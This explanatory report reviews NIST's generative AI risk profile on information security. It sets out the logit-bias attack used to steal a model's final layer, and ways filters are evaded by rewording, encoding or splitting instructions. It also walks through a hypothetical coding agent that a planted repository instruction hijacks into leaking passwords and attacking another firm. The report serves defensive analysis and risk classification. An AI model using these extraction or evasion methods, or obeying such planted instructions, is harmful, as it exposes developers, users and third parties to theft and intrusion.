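The scores for A and B are not multiples of each other, so they point in two independent directions. C's scores equal B's minus A's, so they add no new direction, and no other prompt's scores will either. An attacker who sees only the right-hand column can therefore work out that the hidden width is two.

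With a real model, the attacker sends thousands of random prompts and counts the independent directions in the scores. Rounding errors make the count unreliable, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much each direction contributes. The contribution drops sharply after the last real direction. On an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

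OpenAI's service gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bonus to the score of any token they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores by using the bonus to push a few tokens at a time into the top five, then subtracting it.

The researchers recovered all of the matrix *W* for two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and confirmed hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The recovered matrix was correct except for an unknown mixing of its columns, which can't be determined from the scores. For instance, doubling every number in *W* and halving every hidden vector leaves the scores unchanged. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the width, for $200 and $800, and withheld it at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the matrix for these models would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

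The last layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers and no immediate practical consequence of learning the last one, though the width gives a clue to the model's total size. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports that the scores can sometimes reveal a bottleneck one layer further down, but this is still far from a copy of the model. OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini's team told them about the attack. A competitor may learn more by training its own model on another model's answers, though Carlini's team left open which method is the greater threat.

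### The state of defence

Developers can block this form of extraction by restricting what their services reveal, though this also limits legitimate users. They can counter poisoning by screening training data, checking the finished model for backdoors and continuing to train it on clean text, but none of these is a proven remedy. Prompt injection is the hardest to stop, because an assistant has to read outside text to be useful.

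Filters look for malicious text in a model's input or suspicious text in its output. Attackers can get past them by rewording an instruction, encoding it, or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Bhatt and colleagues propose measuring this trade-off by the share of harmless prompts a model refuses.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, as OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes. OpenAI later built GPT-Red, a model that writes injections, and used them to train GPT-5.6. According to The Hacker News (2026), one type of direct injection worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model also scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's tests of indirect injection.

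That is a large improvement, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the figures come from OpenAI's own test environments and don't show how likely a real breach is. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November that training on more injections had left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. An organisation following MS-2.7-007, the profile's action on red-teaming, should therefore not judge a test by the number of successful attacks it finds.

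Limits on what an agent may do are more dependable, because they don't require the model to recognise an attack. In 2023, NVIDIA advised treating everything a model writes as potentially malicious, and giving each action only the permissions of the least trusted party whose text is in the prompt. Under this rule, an assistant with the soup page in its prompt could still write a summary but could not open the user's mailbox. The drawback is that many people want an agent precisely so that it can read messages from strangers and act on them. Asking a human to approve risky steps is a compromise, but Checkmarx has demonstrated an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop that gets round it.

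Monitoring can catch some of the attacks that get through. Dziemian and colleagues point out that records of an agent's actions are often too long for a person to check, and that a hijacked agent's final answer may look normal. Monitoring also helps only if someone can step in before the damage is done.

### NIST's mathematical result

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev about the limits of guardrails, the rules and filters meant to block forbidden prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) treats a guardrail as a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. The main theorem assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. Another version covers real systems, which limit prompt length.

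The main theorem is that for any checker, there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that it can never verify. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical systems. Consider the statement "every program that prints prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of some forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs, stop at the first verified case and print that prompt. The program's length would be little more than the roughly log *n* bits needed to write down *n*. For large *n*, it would be much shorter than *n* bits, yet it would print a prompt that only programs longer than *n* bits can print. This contradiction means the checker cannot verify the statement.

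NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof does not fully support this, because the statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without verifying that statement. A single rule that refused every prompt would stop every attack, although it would also make the system useless. To show that every useful guardrail can be bypassed, Vassilev would need a further argument about systems that let legitimate prompts through. On practical grounds, he argues more persuasively that the same words can be innocent or malicious depending on context, and that nobody could test every prompt a modern model can accept.

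Even on NIST's reading, defence is worthwhile, because the proof doesn't include a method for finding a prompt that works, and new rules can make attackers' search harder. NIST recommends continuous red-teaming, regular updates to guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

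### Whether conventional practice only "may need to adapt"

Conventional security measures have worked better against these attacks than the attacks' novelty might suggest. Microsoft stopped the Bing Chat leak with a standard browser control, LangChain's developers removed the dangerous plug-ins from their core library, and OpenAI and Google restricted the features that made extraction cheap. For problems like these, NIST was reasonable to say that conventional practices "may need to adapt or evolve".

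The profile's advice on prompt injection was too weak. A conventional flaw can usually be fixed, which stops that particular attack, but NVIDIA had already warned in a 2023 post, which NIST cited, that models do not separate instructions from data and that developers could not effectively mitigate injection. NVIDIA's later guide, *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, tells developers to "assume prompt injection". NIST could have said in 2024 that organisations must design their systems to withstand a successful injection. By June 2026 it was urging them to abandon the "one and done" approach to security, which is much firmer advice than the profile gives.

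## How other risk taxonomies divide the same ground

The profile puts AI-assisted attacks and attacks on AI systems into one entry, whereas most other taxonomies either give each its own category or cover mainly one of them. The difference matters because organisations use risk categories to divide work between teams, choose tests and search databases. If a risk is filed under the wrong heading, the people who could deal with it may never see it.

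### The profile's own grouping

Footnote 5 of the profile sorts the twelve risks into three groups: technical risks from malfunctioning models, misuse by humans, and risks to society as a whole. NIST derived the grouping partly from the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the UK government published. Information security appears only under misuse by humans.

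In a footnote, NIST AI 600-1 lists Information Security under misuse by humans. That group clearly fits AI-assisted attacks. It also fits attacks on AI systems if the aim is to separate deliberate harm from accidents, since someone who plants a malicious instruction is misusing the system. But the instruction works only because models don't reliably keep instructions and data apart, a technical weakness that developers need to know about even if nobody has exploited it yet. NIST could have listed Information Security under technical risks as well. It lists Data Privacy in all three groups, and it notes at the end of the footnote that some risks are "cross-cutting".

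The profile's entries also overlap. Under Data Privacy, NIST describes attacks that made LLMs reveal sensitive information from their training data. Such attacks also breach the confidentiality of training data, which is part of the definition of information security. Value Chain and Component Integration covers data and software from poorly vetted suppliers, so a poisoned dataset bought from a supplier falls under both that entry and information security. Footnote 5 classifies the value chain entry as a technical risk and information security as misuse, so the same dataset also falls into both of those categories.

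NIST offers the grouping as "one possible way" to sort the risks, and no suggested action depends on it. The overlaps between risks matter more, because a team that works through the risks one at a time could miss part of a problem or deal with it twice.

### Taxonomies with separate categories

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts 1,612 risks from 65 earlier taxonomies into 24 subdomains. Subdomain 2.2, under privacy and security, covers weaknesses in AI systems and in the software tools and hardware behind them. Subdomain 4.2, under malicious actors, covers the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

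| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of source documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 AI system vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | 37% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% |

Fewer documents mention attacks on AI systems than mention cyberattacks and weapons, but those that do list more risks on the topic, about five each compared with about two. A likely reason is that attacks on AI systems divide into distinct techniques, such as poisoning and extraction, while a taxonomy can cover AI-assisted attacks in a sentence.

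NIST's entry fits badly into this structure. PromptRiskDB's *Information Security*, a third-party copy of the repository's record, lists the entry only under 4.2, with a human cause, deliberate intent and post-deployment timing. If the copy is accurate, the record omits half of NIST's definition. Someone searching the repository for weaknesses in AI systems would not find the entry, and the timing excludes data poisoning, which happens during training. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, and NIST's definition begins with offensive capabilities, which may explain the label. But any single label would lose part of the definition, and two records, one in each subdomain, would preserve both parts.

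MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's current web page, covers more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. Cyberattacks are now numbered 4.3 and fraud 4.2, the reverse of the paper's order, so anyone who combines old and new data by number would mix up the two categories.

The repository's subdomain 7.2 covers something that NIST's definition leaves unclear. It includes AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as cyber-offence, whether the harm comes from malicious people, a misaligned system or a failure. The intrusions of summer 2026, in which models under test broke into real companies' systems, would fit there without anyone having to decide who the attacker was.

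Guides for model developers also separate the use of a model in cyberattacks from the security of the model itself. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats cyber offence as a systemic risk and the security of the model as a duty of its developer. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) applies the AI RMF, as NIST's profile does. It covers misuse for cyber weapons under Map 5.1, where a developer works out what harm a model could do, and the protection of model weights under Measure 2.7. Both also cover backdoors that may be impossible to remove.

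NIST itself has since split the subject. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply NIST's general framework for cybersecurity to AI. Their preliminary draft has three focus areas:

- Secure covers the protection of an organisation's own AI systems.
- Thwart covers resilience against attackers who use AI.
- Defend covers the use of AI in the organisation's own cyber defence, and the difficulties that come with it.

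Secure and Thwart match the two halves of the profile's definition. Defend has no counterpart there because the profile lists risks, and defensive use is mostly a benefit. The profile's actions on AI-assisted attack mostly involve testing a model for misuse, which is a job for whoever builds or deploys it. Thwart is for companies that fear an AI-assisted intrusion. They can't control the attacker's model, but they can strengthen their own systems.

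The three areas overlap, and Cuthill says in NIST's announcement that "every organization will have to deal with all three". The draft's tables show them side by side, but Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether separate versions would be more useful, so in December 2025 NIST had not decided how much to separate them.

### Taxonomies that cover mainly one side

Security specialists have produced several catalogues of attacks on AI systems, including OWASP's list of ten risks for LLM applications and ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises both for limited coverage of agents, a system's whole life cycle and the harmful content that can cause or result from an attack. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but OWASP has also seen a need for more on agents and now has a separate list for them.

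Section 2.9 of the profile cites NIST's catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Earlier editions were numbered NIST AI 100-2. According to MeriTalk, the March 2025 edition treats predictive AI separately from generative AI, which faces prompt injection and misuse techniques such as jailbreaking. The November 2026 draft, now numbered SP 2400-102, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also adds an index of attacks on agents, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December. A security team can use the catalogue to describe an attack on its AI system far more precisely than the profile's single label allows, but the catalogue is of little use to a company worried about attackers who use a good model.

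NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is a draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, written mainly for developers of powerful general-purpose models. It covers deliberate harm to public safety, including cyberattacks, but only the risk that a model adds to what attackers could already do. It excludes accidents, so it would not cover the intrusions of summer 2026.

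*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) also leans towards misuse. It derives 314 risk categories from eight government policies and 16 company policies. Its security group includes confidentiality, integrity and availability, the same three terms that NIST uses for damage to an AI system. In AIR 2024, however, they mostly concern damage that a user does to someone else's system with a model's help. This is because the company documents are acceptable-use policies. They set out what customers may not do with a model, so there is little reason for them to cover how an outsider might attack it.

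The choice of categories affects what researchers test. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often 22 models refused 5,694 risky requests based on the AIR 2024 categories. One request asks for steps to reverse-engineer a program and exploit its hidden flaws. The average refusal rate ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for the best Claude 3 models. A high rate is some evidence that a model won't readily help an attacker, but very little evidence about whether it would obey an instruction hidden in a web page. A buyer who saw a good score under "security" could easily assume the test covered both.

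Even guides that focus on either securing AI systems or preventing their misuse overlap in places. Someone may, for example, jailbreak a model to get its help with attacking someone else. NIST AI 800-1 is a guide to misuse, but one of its seven objectives is to secure the model against unauthorised access, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

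### Grouping by origin or by intent

IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by where they originate: in a model's inputs, during inference (when the model is in use), in its outputs, or outside the technology. Poisoned training data therefore belongs with inputs, prompt injection with inference, and malicious code written by a model with outputs. This arrangement helps engineers see which stage of a system to inspect. It also splits information security, the ninth entry in NIST's list, across several headings, so IBM provides tools that link its risks to those in other taxonomies, including NIST's.

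*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, comes closest to NIST's approach. It has a single category, Security and Misuse, which covers attacks specific to AI, conventional system security, and harmful misuse. It lists NIST's ninth entry, information security, as one of the category's closest equivalents. The taxonomy groups the three together because they all involve deliberate attackers. Studying what an attacker might do is a different discipline from checking whether a system works reliably.

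Eticas also has a separate category for agents. The profile has none, and IBM has since added one to its atlas. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 frameworks and found direct coverage of agents only in IBM's atlas and in frameworks written specifically for agents, all from 2025 or later. Eticas used its own judgement to decide which categories match, but the dates alone make the gap unsurprising, since the profile was published in July 2024.

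### One incident under four taxonomies

Suppose a software company, Alder, uses a coding agent. An attacker hides an instruction in a public code repository, and the agent reads it while looking for an example. The agent sends Alder's cloud passwords to the attacker, who uses them to take control of the agent and directs it to break into a second company, Birch. The labels would be roughly as follows.

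| Taxonomy | Planted text hijacks the agent | Agent leaks Alder's passwords | Attacker uses the agent against Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profile | Information Security | Information Security, perhaps Data Privacy | Information Security |
| MIT repository (current numbering) | 2.2, AI system vulnerabilities | 2.2, perhaps 2.1, privacy | 4.3, cyberattacks |
| Cyber AI Profile | Secure, for Alder | Secure, for Alder | Thwart, for Birch |
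| Eticas | Security and Misuse: AI-specific attacks | Privacy and Confidentiality | Security and Misuse: harmful misuse |

The leak is the hardest step to classify. Stolen passwords fall outside NIST's short definition of information security, though they fit the longer text in section 2.9 better. Data Privacy would apply if the passwords count as sensitive data. If Alder had built the repository's code into its own product, Value Chain and Component Integration would apply too. Eticas's category for agents could apply at every step.

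The last column fits both sides of NIST's definition, because the agent is a compromised system and also the attacker's tool. Alder's staff would probably record a prompt injection, while Birch's would record an intrusion and might never learn that an AI agent carried it out. In a database with separate categories, the two reports could be filed under different headings with no link between them. The profile's single label would group them, but it would not show that there were two victims or that each needed a different defence.

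### One category or two

The strongest reason for using one category is that an attack on an AI agent can lead to an attack by an agent, as in this incident. An organisation that studies the two separately may miss the connection. Both kinds of work also draw on much of the same expertise. NIST's *AI Research* page on security notes that some of the cyber risks of AI systems are "common (or identical)" to those of other software. Someone who knows how an intruder moves through a network can help protect an AI system and resist an AI-assisted attack.

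However, different people are in charge of the two sides, so "improve information security" would be a poor instruction to give all of them. In the example, Alder decides what its agent may read and which passwords it can reach. Birch has no control over either, but it can patch its own software. The model's developer can train the model to resist injections and can watch for signs of misuse, as NIST AI 800-1 recommends.

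AI-assisted attacks and attacks on AI systems are also measured differently. A model could do very well on ExploitGym and also be hard to hijack, so a combined score would be hard to interpret. Eticas has a useful rule for such cases, which is to split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods and to merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. By that rule, the two should be separate entries, even if they share a heading.

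The case for two entries is stronger, mainly because a list of risks is meant to help people decide what to do. With a single label, a reader who wants the profile's few actions on AI-assisted attack has to go through all 51 actions tagged Information Security. Separate tags under a common heading would fix this without moving either half of the definition to another part of the document. Incidents that involve both halves are a smaller problem, since an organisation can give one incident two tags, whereas a single tag doesn't show which half applies.
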